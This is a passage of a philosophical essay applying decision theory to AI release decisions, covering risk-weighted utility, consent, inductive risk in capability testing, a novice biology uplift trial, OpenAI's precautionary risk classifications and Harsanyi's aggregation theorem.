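Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C, because they will probably get nothing either way and D has the bigger prize. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Under the independence axiom, those tickets should therefore not affect either choice, and without them the two choices are identical. So no utility function gives A a higher expected utility than B and also gives D a higher expected utility than C.

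Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory, at first had the preferences that Allais predicted. After laying out the problem by ticket numbers, he decided that those preferences were a mistake and changed them, whereas Allais thought the axiom was wrong.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends people who choose A and D. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a reasonable person can care about a gamble as a whole, including how bad its worst outcome is. Her theory keeps probabilities and utilities and adds a function r, which reflects how much weight a person gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For the release example:

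Risk-weighted value of release = −L + r(1 − p) × (1 + L)

The formula starts with the value of the worst outcome, −L, and adds the difference in value between a harmless release and a disaster, weighted by r. If r(x) = x, the result is the ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(x) = x², which gives less weight to any chance short of certainty. With L = 100 and p = 0.001, this lowers the value of release from 0.899 to 0.798. The break-even probability of disaster falls from about 0.0099 to about 0.0050.

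An ordinary evaluator with L = 200 would have almost the same break-even probability. An analyst who measured the cautious evaluator's values with the standard gamble, which assumes that r(x) = x, would estimate her L at about 200, mistaking her attitude to risk for an opinion about how bad the disaster is.

The two evaluators behave differently when a regulator tosses a coin and blocks release on heads. Suppose L is 100 for the cautious evaluator and p is 0.004. Without the coin, release has a risk-weighted value of:

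−100 + 0.996² × 101 = about +0.19

With the coin, she has a 0.998 chance of avoiding disaster and a 0.498 chance of getting the benefit, so the value is:

−100 + 0.998² × 100 + 0.498² × 1 = about −0.15

She would therefore release the model if there is no coin toss and withhold it if there is one. The coin toss halves the chance of disaster and roughly halves the weight she gives the disaster, but it cuts the weight she gives the benefit by three quarters. An ordinary evaluator prefers release with or without the coin toss whenever p is below her break-even probability.

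Defenders of independence have a good reply, which is that the cautious evaluator's decision depends on whether she makes it before or after the toss, even though the coin tells her nothing about the model. If she has to decide before the toss, she withholds the model. If she can wait and the coin lands tails, she faces the original choice and releases it. She can foresee this and plan around it, perhaps by asking the regulator to toss first, and whether the inconvenience makes her irrational is still in dispute. In the standard theory, though, she can express her caution only through the shape of her utility curve, and no shape will make her change her decision because of the coin.

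### Which outcomes count as different?

An analyst can also defend the people who choose A and D by distinguishing between two ways of getting nothing. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B gets nothing and knows that A would have made him a millionaire. That may feel worse than getting nothing under D, where he expected nothing anyway. If the analyst gives these outcomes different utilities, the preferences no longer violate independence.

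Fairness raises the same issue. Suppose a developer can give only one of two hospitals early access to a medical model and thinks both would benefit equally. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin between them is as good as picking one. A developer who prefers the coin toss because it is fairer violates the axiom, unless "the second hospital gets access after a fair draw" and "the second hospital gets access because the developer picked it" count as different outcomes.

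In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, stay at home than visit Rome, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If staying at home counts as a different outcome in each case, his preferences are no longer circular. But anybody could defend any preferences in this way, and then the axioms would rule out nothing.

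Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Deciding whether a difference in fairness or cowardice qualifies requires a judgement about what is worth caring about, and that judgement doesn't follow from the axioms.

One of the main arguments for decision analysis was that it could catch a client's inconsistencies. But an analyst can catch them only by rejecting some of the distinctions that the client offers, and rejecting a distinction is a value judgement. This makes it difficult to defend the method as neutral.

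In a release decision, the analyst may have to decide whether 1,000 deaths in an attack that used this developer's model are a different outcome from 1,000 deaths in the same attack with a rival's model. If attackers would switch to the rival's model, just as many people will die, and the developer has a reason to withhold only if the analyst treats the two outcomes as different.

### Rights and consent

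Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, did not think that a developer could simply apply the method to risks that fall on other people. In a 1980 paper, he wrote that a person may use these methods to decide about risks to his own life, or appoint an agent to do so. For risks to anyone else, his rule was that "no one may impose a large risk on another without his consent". Society would limit the loss that one person may impose on another through a risk of death. A court could forbid anything above that limit, unless whoever imposed the risk had insurance to cover the damages.

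Howard's rule concerns who may use the method on whose behalf, so it applies before anyone assigns utilities. It is also far from neutral. Howard writes that the only other ethical system with a claim to consistency is one in which a king, party, government or church can do whatever it likes to anyone, and many people who accept all four axioms would disagree. But if he is right, a developer cannot use its own L to justify a large risk to people who never appointed it as their agent.

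An analyst could instead include consent in the description of each outcome. "Harmless release" would become "harmless release that exposed people to a risk they had not agreed to" and would get a lower score. Philosophers call this consequentializing, because it turns a rule about how to act into a ranking of consequences. It is one way to make decision analysis fit the deontological theories on Keeney's list.

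Suppose that exposing people to risk without their consent carries a penalty of 2 on the release scale. With L = 100 and p = 0.001, the value of release drops from +0.899 to about −1.1, so the developer should withhold the model. But if the model's benefit were three times as large, release would score about +0.9 and the developer should go ahead. A large enough benefit can therefore outweigh the lack of consent. Someone who thinks that a developer may not impose the risk at all, whatever the benefits, would disagree. Making the penalty infinite would bring back the problems with continuity, especially if withholding also exposes people to some risk.

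A second difficulty is that it can matter who commits the violation. Suppose that by releasing first, the developer would deter two rivals from releasing similar models without consent. Each violation lowers utility by 2, so the analysis counts preventing two violations by committing one as a reason to release. Many people who believe in rights would deny that the developer may wrong some people to stop its rivals from wronging others. The analyst can avoid this result by counting only the developer's own violations. But then two developers with the same moral beliefs need different utility functions, because each counts only its own violations.

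With enough adjustments, an analyst can often make the calculation agree with the original rule in every case. Defenders of consequentializing would say that the calculation then leaves out nothing important. Tribe disagrees because he thinks people also care about the reasons for a choice. He says that a right such as the right to breathe may fail to meet a human need if the person has it only because the arrangement is efficient. A developer that withholds a model because consent scored −2 and the benefits only +0.9 has obeyed the rule this time, but it would lose its reason to obey if it built a product with large enough benefits.

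### What is easy to measure

Tribe also argues that policy analysis tends to favour whatever people can measure. Clients often want an analysis to persuade somebody else, so an answer that looks objective is more useful to them. This pressures analysts to convert everything to a common unit and leave out what they cannot convert. In a study of pollution in the Delaware estuary, analysts put dollar values on better swimming, fishing and boating. Tribe doubts that they measured even these properly, and the figures could not show what cleaner water was worth to future generations or to the aquatic life.

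Raiffa noticed the same problem in 1964, when he spent a summer reviewing the methods of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and often found that "the hard drove out the soft". He responded by developing multi-attribute utility theory with Keeney, but analysts were still tempted to leave out whatever was hard to score. In a 1978 talk to young analysts, he complained that studies ignored beauty and ethical traditions for this reason.

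Tribe accepts that the logic of the method does not require this. An analyst can describe a value in ordinary words, treat it as a limit on the options, and calculate how much respecting that limit would lower the score. In the release example, the developer could insist on a chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000. The delayed release, with its extra safeguards, meets this condition. For the evaluator with L = 100, it scored only about 0.004 less than releasing at once. The developer can then decide whether the limit is worth that loss without putting a number on what it protects.

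But somebody has to ask for that calculation. Tribe points out that analysts mostly serve people with strong interests and the means to hire them. Nobody is likely to hire an analyst to study a harm that is spread thinly over a whole population or falls on people not yet born. A developer, for example, will know its expected revenue from a release in some detail, but is less likely to have commissioned a study of what happens to public trust when anyone can fake a video.

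The scope of the problem can favour some people too. Raiffa remembers a seminar on where to put firehouses in New York City. One critic said the real problem was preventing fires, which made it a question about housing. Others blamed the distribution of income. Raiffa thought the original talk was perfectly reasonable, and an analyst has to limit the problem somewhere. But an analyst who studies only firehouse locations will not recommend better housing, even if it would prevent many fires.

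Dobbe and colleagues describe a dispute in which both sides said they wanted a safe product. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, by comparing photos of members of Congress with public arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk task. Dobbe and colleagues say that Amazon had designed the system around agreements with its customers, while the ACLU was concerned with the people the system might misidentify. An analysis that accepted either side's definition of safety would have largely decided the dispute.

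The main defenders of decision analysis do not claim that a problem's set-up is neutral. Keeney says that every analysis has ethical implications. Raiffa tells analysts to ask who is supporting the study, whether the sponsors have a hidden agenda, and whether they want help with a decision or support for one they have already made.

### Taking wants as given

Tribe also objects to the claim that clients decide what to want and analysts only work out what follows. He says that using wants as the only measure of what is good is already a major value judgement. His example is Los Angeles County, where officials had put more than 900 plastic trees and shrubs along a boulevard because construction had left too little soil for real ones. If plastic trees satisfied people just as well, an analysis based on human wants would find no reason to prefer real trees.

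A defender can reply that a utility function can include a preference for real trees for their own sake. Tribe thinks that describing an obligation as a preference gradually changes it. Someone who feels a duty to protect a wilderness from mining learns to argue that visitors would miss the scenery, because officials listen to that kind of argument. The original sense of duty may then fade. This psychological claim is plausible, but Tribe supports it with an illustration rather than data.

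Rowen's *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid*, in the same volume, describes a more ambitious kind of analysis, which invents and compares ends as well as means. It would let an analyst ask whether the county should want plastic trees at all. But an analyst who helps a client invent new ends can't also claim to take the client's ends as given.

The decision itself can also change what people want. Villiger discusses how film recommendation software can make its predictions more accurate by learning what viewers like, or by showing them the same kind of film until they come to like it. An AI model that people talk to every day might have a similar effect. Suppose its benefit is 1 when judged by what users want before release, but 3 when judged by what they will want after a year of using it. If the harm from a disaster is the same, L falls from 100 to about 33 and the break-even probability rises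 from about 1% to 3%. Users' wants don't determine which figure to use, because the choice is between their wants before release and their wants a year later.

Of the three claims, only the one about clients holds, and only in a weaker form. If one person is deciding for herself, accepts the axioms and agrees with the list of outcomes, an analyst can work out what her present preferences imply without judging whether she ought to have them. The other two claims fail because some reasonable sets of values do not fit the axioms unless someone redescribes the outcomes or relaxes an axiom, and every way of setting up a problem favours someone. An analyst who reports that L is 100 should therefore say whose preferences the number represents, and at what time.

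## Can the risk estimates be kept free of values?

The two evaluators in the release example disagreed about L, but they had read the same safety tests and accepted the same p, 0.001. Many people think all such decisions should work this way, with experts supplying the probabilities and decision-makers supplying the values. Roussos (2023) calls this the neutral advisor ideal in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*. One democratic argument for it is that voters choose politicians partly for their values, but nobody elects scientists, so a scientist whose values affect an estimate gains influence over policy that no voter granted. Similarly, a developer's testing team whose values affect its estimates could sway a release decision that it has no authority to make.

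### How sure is sure enough?

The best-known argument against the ideal comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner argues that the strength of evidence required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but weaker evidence will do for accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

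Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and of the harm that follows.

Suppose a testing team has to declare whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. If the team declares the capability present, the developer adds safeguards. Needless safeguards cost 1, a missed capability costs 50, and a correct verdict costs nothing extra. If q is the probability that the model has the capability, then:

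Expected cost of declaring it present = (1 − q) × 1

Expected cost of declaring it absent = q × 50

The team should declare the capability present when 1 − q is less than 50q, that is, when q is above 1/51, or about 2%. More generally, if missing a capability is R times as bad as imposing needless safeguards, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). This has the same form as the break-even probability for release, with R in place of L.

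A team that puts q at 10% should declare the capability present if R is 50 but absent if R is 4, which sets the threshold at 20%. The word "present" can also mislead people who hear only the verdict, because with R at 50 a team might declare a capability present while 97% sure that the model lacks it.

### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys. A single verdict of safe or unsafe will be wrong for one of them, but both can combine a probability with their own values.

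In the release example, suppose p is 0.001 because there is a 2% chance (q) that the model has the dangerous capability and, if it does, a 5% chance that releasing it leads to the disaster. If the testers report only the verdict that the capability is absent, and the evaluators take q to be 0, then p is 0 and both evaluators release the model. If the testers report that it is present, and the evaluators take q to be 1, then p is 0.05 and both withhold it. In both cases the evaluators agree only because the testers have in effect made the decision for them. If the testers instead report the 2% chance, the evaluator with L = 100 releases the model and the one with L = 10,000 withholds it, as their values require.

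Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who announces that the probability is 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of any kind, including hypotheses about probabilities. He admitted that his view faced great difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. His view also departs from ordinary scientific practice, since textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without saying how probable they are.

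Jeffrey's answer works quite well for someone making a private bet, who only needs a degree of belief to act on. But a testing team has to decide when it has done enough work to stop, and then write down a number for other people to use. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* also defends Rudner's answer by distinguishing private decisions from public ones.

### Choices made before the estimate

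Scientists who never state a conclusion still have to decide how to collect and classify their data. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds inductive risk in these earlier decisions too, in studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer.

In the most influential of these studies, published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats for two years. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours. In the third review, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will tend to overstate dioxin's danger, which leads to needless regulation, while one who counts none of them will tend to understate it, which leads to more illness.

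Hiding which rats received which dose can stop pathologists from favouring one result, but it didn't fully work here. At the two higher doses, where most of the borderline growths appeared, the livers also showed signs of poisoning that an expert would recognise.

People who grade an AI model's answers face the same problem. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about dangerous biology, and the graders find four answers clearly useful to an attacker and 12 borderline. The model's score is 4% or 16%, depending on whether they count the borderline answers as useful. An evaluator who sees only the score can't correct for that choice.

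The size of a study also limits the risks it can detect. The rat study had 50 female rats at each dose. A dose that gave cancer to one more rat in a hundred would have caused half an extra case on average, too few to detect. The same increase among millions of people would be a public health disaster. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose of dioxin set limits about 100 times looser than countries that assumed there was none.

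Douglas argues that when the evidence leaves a choice open, and scientists can foresee the harm from choosing wrongly, they should take that harm into account. Scientists can't leave the choice to the decision makers if the decision makers never learn that there was one. Douglas does not think that values can replace evidence, and wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

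### A defence of neutral estimates

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), MacGillivray defends the older ideal of keeping values out of risk estimates. He accepts that people need values to choose which risks to study and what to do about them. But he thinks weighing evidence, estimating quantities and choosing models should aim only at the truth.

He makes several arguments for this. Regulators usually need to know how large a risk is and how each available response would change it, rather than whether something is dangerous, because almost everything is dangerous to some degree. The harm from an error also depends on the response. Overestimating a flood risk does much more harm if the government then moves a whole town than if it improves its emergency plans, and the scientist may not know which it will do. Other people may later use the same estimate for decisions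 that the scientist never considered.

MacGillivray says that the testers can include uncertainty about a probability in the probability itself. If they think that 1% and 3% are equally likely to be the right value of q, they should report 2%. They can also report how much they expect new data to change that estimate. Where several methods are reasonable, they can try them all and report the range. Value judgments then go into a separate decision analysis, where everyone can see them.

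Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that somebody still has to choose which methods to try, and how many. Suppose the testers use four methods and get values of q between 0.5% and 10%. With a 5% chance that the capability leads to disaster, p is between 0.00025 and 0.005. The evaluator with L = 100 would release the model anywhere in that range, since her break-even probability is about 0.0099. A fifth, more pessimistic method gives a q of 25% and a p of 0.0125, so she would withhold the model. If the testers leave out the fifth method because it seems far-fetched, she won't know that her decision depended on that choice.

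This reply seems right, but estimates still depend less on values than verdicts do. To give a verdict, the testers must choose a value for R. If they report a range instead, the evaluators can apply their own R, and the testers' values can affect the result only through the choice of methods, which the testers can publish. The size of that effect depends on how much the reasonable methods disagree. With plenty of good data, they may all give nearly the same answer.

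An organisation can also make some of these choices in advance. For example, a developer could fix a rule for borderline answers before testing begins, which would stop individual graders from following their own preferences. MacGillivray notes that many regulators have such rules, but concedes that the rules move the value judgement to whoever writes them. Hicks and colleagues think that these judgements can draw on the values of the public or its representatives, so scientists could abandon the ideal without imposing their own values. MacGillivray objects that public consultations have mostly dealt with how to frame a problem and have not covered the technical work of estimating risks.

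### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Evidence about what AI models can do is often limited, which leaves a lot of room for values to influence risk estimates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large experiments on whether language models help beginners with dangerous laboratory skills. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The experiment randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations.

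Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

Going by those figures, the models did not seem to help, but so few people succeeded that the comparison is weak evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

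The other results were somewhat more favourable to the models. People with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance when the analysis counted everyone and treated dropouts as failures, but met it when the analysis included only people who had attended nearly all the sessions.

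After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that the models lowered the chance of success. The probability that they helped at all was 85.5%.

Whether this counts as a dangerous capability depends on how much help is dangerous and on how bad each mistake would be. The probabilities below, apart from the first, are rough estimates from the published interval, assuming the logarithm of the multiplier has a bell-shaped distribution. The last column shows the lowest R at which a team should declare the capability present.

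| Help that counts as dangerous | Probability that models give at least this much | Lowest R for declaring it present |
|---|---|---|
| any increase in success | 85.5% | 0.2 |
| 1.5 times the success rate | about 41% | 1.4 |
| 2 times | about 13% | 7 |
| 3 times | about 0.9% | 110 |

Two readers can interpret the trial correctly, agree that doubling a novice's success rate would be dangerous, and still disagree about what developers should do. A cautious reader with R = 50 has a threshold of about 2%, so she concludes from the 13% that developers should act as though the models have the capability. A permissive reader with R = 4 has a threshold of 20%, so he concludes that they need not. If both decided that only a tripling was dangerous, they would agree that the models had not reached that level.

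A reader who considered only whether the main result was statistically significant would side with the permissive view, perhaps without noticing that this involved a value judgement. The usual 5% standard limits how often researchers report an effect that isn't there, but it does not by itself limit how often they miss a real one. For a given number of participants, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

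Both readers also have to decide how far the trial applies to the real danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, so completing the sequence would not show that a person could do it at home. But they warn against treating their results as a worst case, because models improve and people get better at using them. Someone with R = 50 has more reason to worry that the trial understates the danger, since she loses far more if it does.

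### OpenAI's precautionary classifications

In July 2025, while the trial was still running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" for biological and chemical risk, a capability threshold that triggers extra safeguards, and described this decision as precautionary. OpenAI said in the system card, a safety report released with the model, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

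In February 2026, OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which became its first launch treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the model's system card, OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

These decisions make sense under Rudner's argument. If a missed capability is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards, a developer should act once the probability exceeds about 2%, long before it has definitive evidence. But "cannot rule out" sets no minimum probability. Testers can hardly ever rule out a capability completely, so OpenAI must regard some probabilities as small enough to ignore, and how small depends on how bad it considers each mistake. Neither of its explanations gives a probability or compares the harm from the two mistakes. If OpenAI had put q at 5% for one of these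 models, its decision would imply that R was at least 19, but an outsider can't work out either number from the classification alone.

OpenAI said that it was *treating* the models as High, which is different from saying that they had the capability. Jeffrey drew a similar distinction, borrowed from the statistician Bruno de Finetti, between accepting a hypothesis and choosing the action that would be best if it were true. Other people who use the result can easily miss the distinction. An evaluator who took "High" to mean that the model certainly had the capability would put p at 0.05 in the release example, even if OpenAI's own testers put q at only 2% and p at 0.001.

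The harm done by needless safeguards also deserves more attention than it usually gets. MacGillivray complains that supporters of the argument from inductive risk tend to treat overregulation as merely an expense for industry, although it can harm people's health too. Safeguards on a biology model might block questions from researchers working on a vaccine, and safeguards on a coding model might hinder people trying to fix security flaws. If these effects raise the loss from needless safeguards from 1 to 5, while the loss from a missed capability stays at 50, the threshold rises from about 2% to about 9%.

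OpenAI released both models with safeguards, so a mistaken "High" would have done fairly little harm. If the label had required the company to withhold the models, a mistaken "High" might have meant a loss of 25, and the threshold for applying it would have been one in three. Testers who put q at 10% should apply the label if it leads to safeguards, but not if it stops the release.

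## Whose values should count when people disagree?

The harm from a mistake depends partly on who bears it. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) describe a hypothetical clinic deciding whether its radiologists should use AI to help find cancer in scans. If the clinic counts only the diagnoses, using AI scores 0.40 and working without it scores 0.18. But if the clinic also counts the blame it expects for errors the AI causes, the score for using AI falls to about 0.15, so working without it scores higher.

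### The clinic and its patients

Of every 1,000 patients in the example, 200 have cancer. Without AI, the radiologists find 145 of the cancers and raise a false alarm for 180 healthy patients. With AI, they find 160 cancers and raise 160 false alarms. Finding a cancer is worth 2 to the clinic and correctly clearing a healthy patient is worth 1, while a false alarm costs 1 and a missed cancer costs 10. The expected utility per patient is therefore:

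With AI: 0.16 × 2 + 0.64 × 1 − 0.16 × 1 − 0.04 × 10 = 0.40

Without AI: 0.145 × 2 + 0.62 × 1 − 0.18 × 1 − 0.055 × 10 = 0.18

Radiologists using the AI find 25 cancers that they would have missed alone and miss 10 that they would have found, for a net gain of 15. Lehner and Yeo suppose that reviews trace 80% of those ten misses to the AI, and that each traced miss harms the clinic by a further 30 through reprimands and lawsuits. Each extra cancer found would earn the clinic a credit of 5, but only 1% of these successes are noticed, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. Per patient, the blame comes to 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24 and the credit to 0.025 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.00125. False alarms add a little more blame and credit, which makes the total about −0.25.

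These numbers are illustrative, and the clinic's choice is sensitive to them. If reviews traced only 70% of the misses, the clinic would narrowly prefer to use the AI. The patients' interests don't depend on that percentage. The AI reduces both missed cancers and false alarms, so before the scan, anyone who wants a correct diagnosis should prefer that the clinic use it. This holds even though the −10 for a missed cancer reflects the clinic's malpractice costs rather than the patient's loss.

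Lehner and Yeo conclude that the clinic would be wise to avoid the AI. That may be right for the clinic, but it would be a mistake to treat the clinic's utility as society's. Some of the clinic's loss from being blamed is only a transfer, since a patient receives the money the clinic pays in a settlement.

The clinic's interests can also affect how it uses the AI. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, radiologists accept any reading that the AI is confident about and handle the other cases themselves. In another, they ignore the AI whenever it finds no cancer, which removes almost all the blame. The second arrangement suits the clinic much better, but where the AI and the radiologists disagree most often, it reduces the improvement in outcomes by about 15%, from 0.078 to 0.066.

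Lehner and Yeo took the idea from a real case. In September 2023 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company, published a study in which its cars caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers offering a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's licence, and General Motors gave up on self-driving taxis about a year later. Regulators had some reason to be wary of the company's own study, but Lehner and Yeo note that overall safety rates did not seem to play a major part in California's decision.

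A developer deciding whether to release a model has similar incentives. If someone uses the model in an attack, journalists will probably find out which model it was, whereas people a withheld model would have helped may never know it. This makes the developer too cautious. But a developer can also be too bold, because it may not have to pay for all the damage. Suppose it collects a tenth of the benefit of a release as revenue, while bankruptcy would limit its share of the loss from a disaster to a hundredth. If the loss is 100 times the benefit for society, it is only 10 times the benefit for the developer. The developer would then accept up to about a 9% chance of disaster, when society should accept only about 1%.

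One response is to report the effects on each group separately. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, imagine a company deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers an AI coding assistant. They would measure its effects on junior engineers, senior engineers, security engineers, managers and end users, and they warn that "aggregation is itself a form of concealment". But they accept that a decision to deploy requires ranking the options, so somebody still has to choose how much weight each group gets.

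### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He imagined a social observer who ranks options on behalf of a whole group, and his theorem needs three assumptions:

- Each person's preferences among lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.
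- The observer's preferences satisfy them too.
- If everyone finds two options equally good, so does the observer. If at least one person prefers an option and everyone else either agrees or is indifferent, the observer prefers it as well. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

From these assumptions it follows that the observer must rank options by a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

Social utility = a₁ × (first person's utility) + a₂ × (second person's utility) + … + a constant

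where the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why the total value has to be a sum of the values for each person, using an example in which fruit is divided between Ann and Bob. The same argument works for a model that could give Ann medical advice and Bob a tutor. Under one plan, the developer tosses a coin and helps both on heads and neither on tails. Under the other, it helps only Ann on heads and only Bob on tails. Each has a 50% chance of getting help under either plan, so if they care only about their own results, both are indifferent between the plans. By the Pareto principle, the plans are then equally good. If helping neither has a value of 0, the value of helping both must equal the value of helping Ann alone plus the value of helping Bob alone.

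Someone who cares about equality might reject this step, because the second plan always leaves one of them without help. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, discuss a harder choice. One option gives A a utility of 3 and B a utility of 1 for certain. Another uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin toss gives both the same expected utility, 2, but the result is more unequal whichever way the coin lands. A person who wants equality has to decide whether she cares more about equal chances or equal results.

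### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Suppose a release has a utility of +2 for A and −3 for B. With equal weights the sum is −1, and with double weight on A it is +1. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 10 changes none of B's choices, but it makes the equally weighted sum −28.

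Harsanyi saw in 1955 that each observer would have their own weights. He later proposed choosing the utility scales so that all the weights were equal, but Mongin and Pivato point out that none of his theorem's assumptions justifies this.

A popular solution is to scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) develops a version for people who also disagree about probabilities. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) uses the same scale in a system for making decisions that affect several groups, and describes the scaling as involving no loss of generality. That is correct for one person, but the choice of scale matters a great deal when an analyst adds utilities across people. If Ann's worst outcome from a release decision is a slower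 coding assistant and Bob's is death, both outcomes score 0. The total could then favor an option that gives two people a faster assistant and kills Bob.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest a better basis for equal weights, which requires that we can compare how well off different people are. They assume that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in which person is at which level of well-being. Everyone's utility must then be measured on the same scale and count equally. This assumption is moral, though widely accepted, and it leaves open who counts as "everyone". Whether that includes people who do not exist yet matters most when human survival is at stake.

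### Sen's objection

Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles, so they need not measure well-being.

Suppose one release plan gives two people 5 units of well-being each, while another gives one of them 10 and the other nothing. Utilitarianism ranks the plans equally because both produce a total of 10. But if people are cautious about their own well-being, each person's utility might be the square root of their well-being. The utilities then sum to about 4.5 for the equal plan and 3.2 for the unequal one, so the equal plan would rank higher under Harsanyi's theorem.

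Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree that the theorem supports utilitarianism only with the extra premise that utility rises in a straight line with well-being. This implies that a double-or-nothing bet on all of a person's well-being is as good for her as keeping what she has, which few people find plausible at first sight. The theorem is still useful without this premise because it connects how cautious people should be about their own well-being with how much priority society should give to the badly off.

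Defenders of Harsanyi have other replies. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) start with someone who accepts utilitarianism for outcomes that involve no risk. If that person's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the theorem's conditions, the theorem's sum is a weighted version of the utilitarian one. Sen also objected that the weights can change whenever people's utility functions do. Mongin (1994) restates the theorem in a more general form and argues that at least one of Sen's main objections has been answered. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen's point is a logical one, which shows that these utilities may fail to measure well-being but not that they do.

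The objection matters when an analyst measures several people's values with the standard gamble, because a person's caution raises L. An analyst who averages their answers may count cautious people as suffering a larger loss when they are only less willing to gamble.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In Harsanyi's theorem, everyone uses the same probabilities, as the two evaluators did when they accepted that p was 0.001. People usually disagree about both facts and values, and the theorem does not hold when they do.

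Suppose that releasing a model will either strengthen national governments or weaken them. A values stronger governments at +10 and weaker ones at −10, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the release will strengthen them. B's values are the reverse, and B thinks there is a 90% chance that the release will weaken them. The release also costs each of them 1. Then:

A's expected utility = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = +7

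B's expected utility = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) − 1 = +7

Both want the release. But an analyst who averages their beliefs and their values will give each effect a 50% chance and a value of 0. That leaves only the cost, so the release scores −1 and the analyst recommends withholding the model.

The analyst could instead average the two expected utilities, which gives +7 and respects A and B's agreement. But the group would then release the model even though, by its own averaged values, withholding is better whether governments become stronger or weaker. In both cases, the average of A's and B's utilities from release is (10 − 10)/2 − 1 = −1.

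A more sophisticated way of averaging will not solve this. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values, adopt any probability on which all members agree, and never choose an option if everyone prefers another. They proved that such a group must always take its beliefs from a single member. Even taking beliefs from one member would not be enough in this example, because A's probabilities combined with the averaged values still give −1. In the version of the result that Mongin and Pivato present, two people with different values can satisfy the conditions only if their probabilities are identical.

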